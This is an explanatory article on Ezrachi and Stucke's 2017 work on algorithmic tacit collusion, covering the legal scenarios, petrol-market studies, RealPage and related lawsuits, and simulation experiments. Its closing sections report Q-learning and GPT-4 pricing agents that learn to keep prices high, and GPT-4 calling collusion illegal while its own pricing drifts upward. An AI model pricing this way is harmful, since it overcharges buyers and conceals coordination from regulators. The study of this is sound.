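# "Two Artificial Neural Networks Meet in an Online Hub": Ezrachi and Stucke's 2017 paper on pricing algorithms and tacit collusion

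## What the paper is, what it builds on and who has cited it

*Two Artificial Neural Networks Meet in an Online Hub* is a 2017 working paper by Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, both law professors who specialise in competition. It is about pricing algorithms, which set or recommend a seller's prices using data on demand, costs and rivals. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that in some online markets these algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Buyers would then pay something like cartel prices, but competition authorities would have no cartel to prosecute.

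Ezrachi and Stucke released the paper on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, and in the Oxford Legal Studies Research Papers. Pembroke College described it as recently published in *New Paper by Professor Ariel Ezrachi Receives Coverage in The Economist*, which also announced a conference for 22 May, so the paper was out by that date. Ezrachi and Stucke had raised the idea in a 2015 working paper and developed it in a 2016 book, *Virtual Competition*. ProMarket (2016), an online magazine on competition policy, reported on a two-year series of their papers about big data and markets.

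### The joke in the title

The abstract opens with a joke for the antitrust lawyers of the future. Two artificial neural networks and a Nash equilibrium walk into an online "(pub) hub", and a few milliseconds later "a unique silent friendship is formed". An artificial neural network is a learning system of many connected units in layers, whose knowledge is spread over the connections and is hard to read. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. The joke describes two pricing programs that have settled, without communicating, on prices neither can profitably cut. Fierce competitors can also be in a Nash equilibrium, but the joke is about one that is comfortable for both sides. Ezrachi and Stucke admit that they do not know how the joke ends or whether future consumers will find it funny.

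Ezrachi and Stucke say they will outline one model of tacit collusion and how it appears online, illustrate how a move to online pricing can hurt buyers, and consider why enforcers may struggle to intervene. They also plan to discuss counter-measures and the effects of secret deals, which they think could sometimes leave consumers worse off. They don't announce an experiment with two neural networks or a mathematical model of them, although a literal reading of the title would suggest one or the other. Apart from the joke about them, neural networks and hubs don't appear in the abstract.

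Ezrachi and Stucke also discuss neural networks in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), a note dated 31 May that they submitted to the OECD's Competition Committee. They concede that most of the strategies they discuss run on ordinary pricing algorithms and do not yet involve advanced neural networks. The note treats networks chiefly as an obstacle to detection, because an authority that audits one may be unable to work out why it chose a price. Ezrachi and Stucke, who were writing as lawyers about where the technology might go, thank two colleagues for help with the technical side of neural networks.

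### Collusion without an agreement

Tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism, occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other's prices, without agreeing to do so. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high this way if each knows that the other will match any cut within the hour.

Competition law mostly doesn't prohibit this, because its rules against collusion require an agreement or something close to one. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a background paper by three members of its Secretariat, sets out the tests. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", and the courts look for "a concurrence of wills". In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies,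 and the Supreme Court has spoken of "a meeting of minds". In practice American courts want "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond the parallel prices themselves, for example that the firms told each other what they intended to do. They want this even though both phrases sound broad enough to cover the petrol stations.

There are decent reasons for this restraint. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, since rivals who face the same rise in costs will often raise prices together. Any sensible seller also takes account of competitors' public prices, and Ezrachi and Stucke accept that one cannot condemn a firm for behaving rationally. An authority also can't simply order sellers to hide their prices, because buyers need to see them. In some American cases, enforcers have taken action against trade bodies for restricting price advertising.

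Not everyone accepts the line between tacit and express collusion. The OECD Secretariat cites the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who argued in 2011 that successful coordination has essentially the same economic effects however firms achieve it, so a test based on how they communicated is too formal. It contrasts him with Judge Richard Posner, who warned against treating tacit collusion as if it were express. Kaplow's economic argument is hard to rebut, but it is even harder to say what a court would tell the petrol stations to do instead.

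In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that existing antitrust law can reach tacit collusion by algorithms, because the assumptions that justify tolerating it among people do not hold for software. According to Sethi, most scholars have instead lamented a "liability gap" for such algorithms. If Sethi is right, Ezrachi and Stucke were too pessimistic about the law, but not about the effect of algorithms on prices.

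### The four scenarios behind the paper

Ezrachi and Stucke refer readers in the abstract to their book for "the four collusion scenarios". The fullest short account is *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017), the version of their 2015 working paper published in the *University of Illinois Law Review*. In it they sort the cases by how much the humans have decided and how much they have left to the machine.

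| Scenario | Who decides the price | Evidence of agreement | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on it, and software carries it out | Strong | Illegal per se |
| Hub and Spoke | One algorithm serves many competing sellers | Mixed | Per se or rule of reason |
| Predictable Agent | Each firm's own algorithm, which the firm designed to react predictably | None | Possible under Section 5 of the US FTC Act or Article 102 of the EU treaty |
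| Digital Eye | A self-learning algorithm with a goal such as maximum profit | None | Unclear |

"Illegal per se" means that a prosecutor need only prove the agreement, and the defendants cannot argue that it did no harm. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs the agreement's effects.

**Messenger** is a conventional cartel that uses software to carry out its agreement. The standard example is the case of David Topkins, whom the US Department of Justice charged in April 2015. Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, and between September 2013 and January 2014 he and other sellers agreed to coordinate their prices. They adopted pricing algorithms that collected competitors' prices for particular posters and applied the rules the sellers had agreed on. The Department described the case as its first criminal prosecution aimed specifically at e-commerce. In 2017 the OECD Secretariat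 knew of no other case of algorithmic collusion that had led to a criminal prosecution. The offence was the sellers' agreement, which would have been illegal even if the software had never worked.

Ezrachi and Stucke also classify a second case as Messenger, though it fits less neatly. In the early 1990s, American airlines filed their fares daily with a shared computer clearing house. According to the Department of Justice, they used the "first ticket date" on a fare to announce increases weeks ahead, then waited to see whether rivals would file the same increase for the same date. The Department alleged that the airlines were negotiating, but it settled the case. According to the Secretariat, it settled because tacit collusion was lawful and explicit coordination was very hard to prove. The border between Messenger and the later scenarios was therefore already blurred when people did the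 signalling.

In **Hub and Spoke**, the sellers rely on the same third party. Ezrachi and Stucke give the example of Uber, whose algorithm sets the fare for many drivers, and of firms that send their cost data to an outside company that suggests the most profitable price. The agreement is vertical, between each seller and the algorithm's supplier, and the sellers need not have agreed on anything with one another. One such contract may be harmless, but a cluster of them across an industry can amount to a conspiracy with the supplier at its centre. The sellers' intent in signing up therefore matters much more than it does in a poster cartel.

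In the **Predictable Agent** scenario, there is no agreement between firms. Each firm designs its own algorithm to react to market changes in a steady and predictable way, knowing roughly what its rivals' algorithms are likely to do. Once a whole industry has done this, tacit collusion becomes easier to sustain and prices rise. Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that an authority might still act if it could prove that a firm intended to change the market in this way.

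Judging by their own OECD note, that prospect is slim. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, covers more conduct than the Sherman Act. But under *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeal case, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show either that firms agreed, at least tacitly, to use the algorithms to avoid competition, or that their conduct was oppressive. Evidence of oppression could include an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent business reason. The Commission lost *Ethyl*, and had lost a similar case in 1980. Firms nearly always have an independent reason to automate their pricing. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that nobody could accuse the first firm in a market to do so of colluding, since its rivals were still too slow to match it. Article 102, on abuse of dominance, is not much more promising, because even if tacit collusion may help to show that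 several firms are dominant together, the authority must then find a separate abuse.

**Digital Eye** is the scenario that Ezrachi and Stucke call the trickiest. The firm gives a self-learning algorithm a target, and the algorithm arrives at tacit collusion by trial and error. Here an investigator finds neither an agreement nor intent, and the executives may not know that the collusion has happened.

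Much of the early debate about this scenario concerned who is responsible for an algorithm's decisions. The law professor Salil Mehra listed three candidates: the "robo-seller" itself, the humans who deploy it, or no one. The OECD Secretariat rejected the last as unrealistic and took the view that, under the law at the time, programs are tools and their operators are responsible for their decisions. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, warned companies in 2017 that they could not hide behind a computer program. But holding a firm responsible for its algorithm's prices does not make those prices illegal if a human manager could lawfully have set them by watching the competition. The law has the same gap for Digital Eye as for ordinary tacit collusion, and in Digital Eye the evidence of intent is missing too.

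The paper's title combines the neural networks of Digital Eye with the hub of Hub and Spoke. It fits the OECD note's broader idea of a hub, in which competitors may share a pool of data and not only an algorithm, because two separate networks could then learn from the same source. It fits slightly less well when sellers share an algorithm, because they would then be using one network, not two.

The "one model of tacit collusion" in the abstract, however, looks more like Predictable Agent. Ezrachi and Stucke tie it to markets with similar products, little brand loyalty, few sellers and visible prices. In the corresponding part of the note, they describe firms that find it rational to "weave the tacit collusion model into the algorithm", which means people are still the ones putting it there.

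### The abstract and the OECD note

The note and the abstract overlap heavily. The note's first paragraph repeats, nearly word for word, the abstract's sentences about algorithms working in "stealth mode" behind a façade of competition, the authors' work of 2015 and 2016, and the market conditions for tacit collusion. Both texts then cover a model of tacit collusion, harm to buyers, problems with enforcement and counter-measures, in that order, but secret deals come last in the abstract and before enforcement in the note. Yet the note cites only the 2015 paper and the book, not the SSRN paper.

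The note and the SSRN paper are different texts. The note mentions a speech by the acting head of the Federal Trade Commission and a victory by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, both reported on 23 May 2017. Pembroke had described the SSRN paper as published before then, so at least some of the note is later than the paper's first version.

This affects how much can be attributed to the paper. The abstract is good evidence that the paper argues that tacit collusion may emerge online under certain market conditions, that new technology may frustrate enforcers, that counter-measures deserve study, and that secret deals can backfire. The detailed case comes from the note, including the studies of petrol prices in Chile, Germany and Australia, the suggestion that algorithms could spread tacit collusion from markets with two sellers to markets with five or six, and the scenario in which firms collude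 on posted prices while tailoring offers to their best customers. There is separate evidence for one specific proposal, the "tacit collusion incubator", a simulation in which an authority would run pricing algorithms on its own computers. Pembroke College linked the paper to the incubator, and the note describes it at length.

### Press coverage and citations

According to Pembroke College, *The Economist* covered the paper in two 2017 articles, "Price-bots Can Collude Against Consumers" and "Data is Giving Rise to a ...", and discussed the incubator among other ideas.

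Ezrachi and Stucke have three texts on algorithmic collusion dated 2017: the SSRN paper, the OECD note and the Illinois article. A scholarly citation to "Ezrachi and Stucke (2017)" could mean any of them, and only the reference list shows which. The OECD Secretariat's background paper uses this citation for the SSRN paper and gives its full title in the reference list.

The Secretariat cited the authors' 2015 paper for the idea of a shared hub and their book for the limits of auditing algorithms. It cited the 2017 paper for measures that authorities might take. Authorities could open market investigations, which in Britain can end in binding remedies without proof of an offence. They could look harder at mergers in markets with as many as five or six significant firms. They could also watch conglomerate mergers, since an algorithm might spot and respond to a rival's punishment in an apparently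 unrelated market. This use of the 2017 paper matches its abstract, in which the authors say that they want to "move the debate forward" from the scenarios to harm and remedies.

The sentences that the Secretariat quotes on these points also appear word for word in the OECD note. Either the paper contained the same passages, or the Secretariat quoted the note but cited the paper. The first explanation has slightly more support, because the Secretariat also credits "Ezrachi and Stucke (2017)" as its source for a passage that is not in the note, from a European Commission report of 10 May 2017.

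Later writers have often cited the authors' other work. Chesterman's book on AI regulation, *We, the Robots?* (2021), lists *Virtual Competition* and the Illinois article in its bibliography but not this paper. The scenarios have also remained in use. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, uses the name "Digital Eye" for the case that worries EU lawyers most, and *Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a King's College London review that shares its main title with the OECD note, treats the taxonomy of collusion scenarios as "established". Because the four scenarios date from 2015 and 2016, their continued use is evidence more of the authors' influence than of this paper's.

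## How algorithms and a shared pricing hub could keep prices high

A seller cuts its price because it expects to win customers before its rivals react. In their OECD note, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke argue that pricing algorithms can let rivals react so quickly that a discount is no longer worth offering. They don't expect this to happen in most markets.

### Why a discount stops paying

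Tacit collusion is easier when sellers are few and their products similar, because buyers compare mainly on price and each seller has only a handful of rivals to watch. The rivals' software must be able to see a price cut at once and match it. It also helps if new sellers find it hard to enter and no buyer is large enough to tempt a seller to cut its price. Frequent small sales suit collusion best. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) contrast this with the US government's bulk purchases of vaccines. Each contract was worth cutting prices to win, and the losers had to wait a long time to retaliate.

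Suppose a petrol station sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 an hour. It cuts its price by 1 cent a litre and its sales double, so it now earns €180 an hour. If its rivals take three hours to match the cut, the station gains €240. After that, it sells 1,000 litres an hour again at a margin of 9 cents, earning €10 an hour less than before the cut. If the rivals match the cut after one second, the station gains about 2 cents before its earnings fall.

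A three-hour delay in matching a competitor's price increase is realistic. According to a 2011 report by Germany's cartel office, which Ezrachi and Stucke quote, Shell and Aral each followed the other's price increases exactly three hours later in 90% of cases.

Even when rivals match slowly, a discount is not always worthwhile. If the lower price stays in place, the station loses its €240 gain within a day. It does better if it can sell cheaply for three hours and then raise its price again along with its rivals. Instant matching rules out this tactic.

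Speed also helps prices rise. If a station raises its price by 1 cent and half its customers leave, it loses €135 over three hours, but only about a cent if its rivals match the increase within a second. Ezrachi and Stucke expect algorithms to complete several rounds of such increases in seconds, whereas firms once announced increases as much as thirty days ahead.

### The repeated-game condition

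Economists treat this situation as a repeated game. Suppose n sellers with equal costs sell an identical product and share a total profit of π in each period. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of π for one period, but the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit afterwards. How strongly this threat deters undercutting depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one euro earned in the next period.

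Keeping to the high price brings each seller π/n now, δπ/n next period, δ²π/n in the one after and so on, which adds up to (π/n)/(1 − δ). This is at least as good as taking π once if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and six need about 0.83. With more sellers, each has a smaller share of the profit from high prices and more to gain by undercutting the others. Ivaldi and colleagues also show that slow price changes raise the threshold. If two sellers can change their prices only every ten periods, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.93, because a seller that undercuts the other earns extra profit for ten periods before the other can respond.

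When the condition holds, sellers can sustain collusion, but they may never reach it. Pricing at cost is also an equilibrium of this game at any discount factor, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which equilibrium will emerge.

The condition is also very easy to meet. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a euro tomorrow is worth about 0.9999 euros today, so even several thousand stations would satisfy it if they repriced once a day. Nobody expects that many stations to collude tacitly, so other obstacles must prevent it in practice, such as discounts that rivals can't see or the difficulty of settling on a price without talking. Going from daily to instant repricing changes the formula's result by almost nothing, so algorithms would have to help overcome those other obstacles to make much difference.

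According to an old maxim, tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke are not sure this is true. Either way, based on evidence from petrol markets, they think algorithms could extend tacit collusion to five or six sellers.

### Three petrol markets

From February 2012, petrol stations in Chile had to post their prices on a government website and keep them up to date. The draft study that Ezrachi and Stucke cite found that margins rose by 10% on average. The published version, Luco's *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure* (2019), put the figure at 9%. Margins rose least, and in places fell, in richer areas where drivers searched harder for cheap petrol.

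In Germany, five companies sold about 65% of the fuel at stations off the motorways. The government required stations to report every price change in real time to a new transparency unit, which passed the data on so drivers could find the cheapest station. Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth compared prices with those of a control group and found that petrol prices rose by 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents a litre and diesel prices by about 2 cents.

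The third study, by Byrne and de Roos, concerns Perth in Australia, where four oil companies and two supermarket chains dominated the market. From 2001 each had to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm. The government put the prices online, and they stayed fixed for 24 hours. Around 2010 BP, the market leader, began experimenting with price rises on Thursdays, initially at the majority of its own stations. Within about two years its competitors had adopted the same pattern. The six firms reached a stable collusive structure 12 years after the scheme began.

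All three studies test the effect of published prices, but none tests pricing algorithms. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that if people can learn to collude from a public list of prices, software that reads the list continuously should do so faster and more reliably. That is plausible, but Perth supports only the first part of the argument. Firms there colluded even though none could match a discount until the next day, which also casts doubt on whether limiting how often prices change would prevent collusion.

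Other studies have contradicted the German result. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices*, compared German stations with French ones and found that disclosure lowered petrol prices by around 2.7% and diesel prices by around 1.8%. Their German prices from before the scheme were reported by users of a smartphone app and may not be representative, but they got similar results when they used official weekly data and compared Germany with the 26 other EU countries. Horvath, in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, studied 6,834 stations and found that margins fell by 1 to 2 cents a litre. In a later study with data up to 2018, Breiderhoff and Dewenter estimate that the scheme cut prices by two to three cents, which reverses Dewenter's earlier finding.

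Montag and colleagues attribute the difference between Chile and Germany to what sellers knew beforehand. The big German oil companies already made their stations check local competitors several times a day, so the scheme mainly informed drivers. In Chile it probably informed sellers too. The Chilean case fits Ezrachi and Stucke's theory better than their own German example, because they worry about what sellers can see.

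Yet taking data away from sellers doesn't always help buyers. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found that competition softened after an antitrust settlement ended one petrol firm's access to rapid, detailed data on rivals' prices. They argue that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own, and that this commitment led to higher margins.

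### Stations that adopted algorithms

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, where the software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station priced. Most of these changes came around the time the software arrived. Because stations that choose to adopt may differ from the rest in ways that affect their margins, the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations.

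Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. Better demand forecasting is an unlikely explanation, because it should also help a local monopolist. This is the best field evidence for Ezrachi and Stucke's mechanism, although it depends on adoption dates the researchers had to infer.

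The size of the effect is less certain. In one working-paper version, Assad reported a rise of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Another draft reported 11% and nearly 38%.

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, used data on which Swedish stations used which software, and when, between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German study. With so few adopters, most presumably faced rivals without AI, and in Germany margins didn't rise in that situation either. Friberg also found that in two-station markets algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did, as the theory requires. These algorithms were mostly simple rule-based programs, so the finding doesn't show whether more advanced ones learn to collude unprompted.

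### One hub for many sellers

If sellers all rely on one hub instead of their own software, the same "brain", as Ezrachi and Stucke put it in the OECD note, responds to the market for all of them. If they also pool their data, each seller's price reflects information about its rivals that it could not have collected alone. A firm may join for the innocent reason that buying this service is cheaper than building it.

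Ezrachi and Stucke's example is a2i Systems, a Danish company whose software set prices for petrol stations in Rotterdam. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2017 that the stations' prices sometimes moved in parallel, by more than 2 US cents a gallon within a few hours. It also reported a trial in which stations that used the software had margins 5% higher than those of a control group. a2i said in its marketing that OK Benzin, a chain with about 700 stations and a quarter of the Danish market, wanted to reduce the cost of price wars "or better yet, to avoid them".

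This shows what customers wanted from the software, but it is weak evidence of collusion. A program that estimated demand more accurately would also raise its users' margins. The company's chief executive described the aim as earning more from people who don't care about price and less from people who do, which a single station could attempt without its rivals' help. Stations' prices can also move in parallel because they have the same rush hours. If the software had softened competition across a town, stations in the control group might have gained as well, and the 5% would understate the effect. Ezrachi and Stucke call the Rotterdam example anecdotal.

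The higher margins that Assad and colleagues found could have come from a common supplier or from separate programs that had adapted to each other. Stations across Germany widely adopted a2i's software, according to Harrington (2024), but other companies sold pricing software there too.

### Competition between hubs

In their 2024 paper *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*, Ezrachi and Stucke argue that a hub can align prices in markets where ordinary tacit collusion would fail because there are many sellers, the products differ or the true prices are private. They compare the hub to a trade association. Among American cartels that prosecutors caught between 1910 and 1972, the median had 14 members if a trade association was involved and six if not. A hub's effect on competition depends on its design. It may leave competition intact if it calculates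 what each client would gain from a discount, but it performs the function of a cartel if it calculates what all its clients would gain from a joint price increase.

Ezrachi and Stucke's new question is what happens when several hubs compete. They imagine 100,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States that all hand their pricing to one of four hubs. Although there are too many stations to collude, there are few enough hubs to do so. Each hub can see the others' prices and knows that the other three control the rest of the market. If one hub starts to discount, the others can undercut its clients in some towns while keeping prices high elsewhere. They call this "secondary algorithmic tacit collusion" because it takes place in the market for pricing services, not the market for petrol.

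The argument is weakest on why a hub would keep prices high. A hub wins business by increasing its clients' profits, and a client whose rivals charge high prices could earn more by undercutting them. Ezrachi and Stucke reply that the hubs will learn that price cuts provoke retaliation and leave all their clients worse off. This reply applies the petrol-station argument to hubs, and it holds only if each hub looks beyond the next sale.

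They cite the German study by Assad and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Wieting and Sapi. The 2021 paper covers about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, where sellers used at least six pricing services. For a typical product with three to five sellers, the price of the most prominent offer rose by less than 0.5% if one seller used such a service, and by more if two did. Both findings are compatible with secondary collusion, but ordinary tacit collusion explains them just as well. The German effect appeared in markets with two or three stations, which hardly need a hub to coordinate.

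### The law on shared pricing software

Even people who doubt the rest of the theory have worried about hubs. In a 2021 review also called *Algorithmic Collusion*, Florian Dorner of ETH Zurich thought it too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms but said that centralised pricing might already justify legislation. American courts have since heard several cases about centralised pricing, and the outcomes have depended largely on whether the competitors pooled confidential data.

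The main case concerns RealPage, a Texas company and the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents. Its programs used landlords' private records, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to competing landlords. Ezrachi and Stucke report that a federal court in Tennessee, ruling in a private lawsuit in December 2023, held that this exchange was the "most persuasive evidence" of an agreement among the landlords. Each landlord had given RealPage its data knowing that its competitors were doing the same.

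The federal government and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two theories under section 1 of the Sherman Act. One is that landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage. The other is that they agreed to use software they knew would align their rents, partly through "guardrails" that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. The second theory is closer to Ezrachi and Stucke's idea of a shared brain, and a court ruling on it would have been more interesting.

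RealPage settled in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any cap on increases must apply equally to decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

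The settlement deals mostly with shared data, so RealPage can go on supplying the same algorithm to competing landlords. The case settled before the court ruled on the merits, so it didn't decide whether a shared algorithm is unlawful by itself.

Several landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, obtained approval for its federal settlement in March 2026 and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The same states filed a consent judgment with LivCor in June. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July.

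Courts ruled the other way in the hotel cases. Guests in Las Vegas alleged that the big hotels had agreed to use pricing software from a subsidiary of Cendyn. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the complaint in October 2023 because the guests had not plausibly alleged an agreement and had not said which algorithms the hotels used, whether the hotels pooled confidential data or how often they accepted the recommended prices. An amended complaint also failed. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely because each licenses the same software.

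California and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using them as part of a conspiracy or coercing a firm into adopting the recommended price. It also makes cases under the state's antitrust law easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law applies only to rental housing, where it bars landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates them.

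## What self-learning systems were expected to add, and what experiments found

The petrol-station software in the Swedish study mostly followed rules that people had written. In the Digital Eye scenario, the software learns on its own that tacit collusion is profitable. This was a forecast in 2017, and economists and computer scientists have since tested it in simulated markets. The results depend heavily on which program sets the prices.

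### The argument in the OECD note

Ezrachi and Stucke describe the "Digital Eye" scenario at length in *Algorithmic Collusion*, their OECD note, though they don't use that name there. They begin with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward over time. Programs that combined this method with neural networks had already learned to play Atari video games and Go. Ezrachi and Stucke expected a similar program, given some basic game theory, to work out for itself that matching high prices would make the most money. They also thought it would collude more steadily than people do, because a computer doesn't fear prison or cut prices in anger.

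Ezrachi and Stucke call tacit collusion the program's "dominant strategy", which is not quite right. A dominant strategy is best whatever the rival does, but a high price is only worth charging if the rival charges one too. The program therefore has to learn how a particular rival reacts, which turned out to matter in the experiments.

Ezrachi and Stucke argue that it may be impossible to show an anticompetitive purpose, because an investigator who examines a neural network won't find a line of code that instructs it to match a competitor. The managers' emails wouldn't help either, since the managers asked only for profit.

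As most of the strategies in the note did not yet use such networks, the evidence for what they might do came from games.

### Poker, Go and a hunting game

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat several top poker players over twenty days in early 2017. Its opponents couldn't always figure out its strategy, and it corrected its weaknesses before they could exploit them. In May, Google's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player with moves that experts found unorthodox.

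Both programs show that a machine can play well in ways that people struggle to follow, but we can learn little about collusion from them. In two-player poker and Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating, whereas two sellers can both gain at their customers' expense. AlphaGo used deep neural networks, but Libratus used no neural network. Libratus computed its strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program plays against itself and shifts towards the moves that would have worked better.

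In a third, more relevant example, Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained pairs of neural-network agents to play two simple games. In one, the agents became aggressive when resources were scarce. In the other, Wolfpack, they learned to hunt prey together. Ezrachi and Stucke wondered whether pricing programs would similarly come to collude tacitly on their own.

In Wolfpack, however, the hunters received a larger, immediate reward for a joint capture. A seller in tacit collusion gives up sales today for fear of retaliation, but the hunters could learn to cooperate without learning about retaliation.

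### Two sellers and a table of numbers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs could learn to retaliate. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that needs no neural network. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. In the basic experiment, two programs each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries.

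Suppose a seller charges price a in situation s, earns profit π and finds itself in situation s′. It then updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor from the repeated game, here 0.95. The last term is the value of the best price available in the new situation. This term lets a seller learn that undercutting its rival brings good profits now but a worse situation next time. The sellers chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often.

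Calvano and colleagues measured the results by the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit the sellers ended up with, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the profit of a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the settings they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. They didn't test the five or six sellers that Ezrachi and Stucke had in mind.

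A program that has learned badly may also charge too much, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. To tell the difference, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Retaliation made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

They also removed the conditions for collusion. Sellers without a memory, which can't punish anyone, earned only modest extra profits. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the gain to 16%, and the limited choice of prices could account for most of the rest. The sellers in the main experiment had evidently learned to collude in the economist's sense, though imperfectly. Their strategies were the best possible replies to each other in only about half the sessions, but the mistakes cost them only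 about 0.2% of their profits on average.

Calvano and colleagues avoided neural networks partly because designing one involves arbitrary choices that would have made the results harder to interpret. But programs without neural networks can also be hard to interpret. The researchers could look up every entry in the tables and still found the strategies hard to describe, because they varied with chance events in each session.

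### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

The economist Ulrich Schwalbe had argued in 2018 that collusion between self-learning algorithms was much harder to achieve than lawyers tended to assume. The Q-learning experiment partly answers this objection by showing that simple programs can learn to collude without communicating, but they learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, the sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes.

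Calvano and colleagues point out that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore helps, but less than it helped AlphaGo, which could use almost everything it had learned against any opponent.

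The simulated market was also much more stable than most real ones. When the researchers let an extra seller enter and leave at random, the gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild and a good share of price cuts were profitable. Random changes in demand had less effect.

### Sellers run by language models

Large language models are neural networks already trained on vast amounts of text, so a firm can use one without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for only 300 periods in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and it wrote plans for its next turn. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.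 The models could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions. The first included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the first, profits were close to a monopolist's. With the second, the average price was 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. When the researchers repeated the first set with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79. The profit gain was about 43%, roughly half what the Q-learning sellers achieved in the same market.

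Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Digital Eye, with neural networks, a profit target and a user who has no bad intent. A cautious user might ask the model first. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the reply was no and described the practice as illegal and unethical. However, the models did not discover high prices purely by trial and error. Fish and colleagues don't know what in the training produces this behaviour, and they raise the possibility that models learn it from published antitrust cases and papers like their own.

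The researchers did find that plans to avoid a price war were one cause of the high prices. They went back to early periods of each session and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its price by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much.

The evidence that the models punish each other is weaker. With the first set of instructions, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller predicted a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period. With the second set, the response was even smaller. In another test, the researchers told the models to prefer early profits to later ones. In a repeated game, this should make collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed. The models may tend to avoid price wars whether or not the rival would start one.

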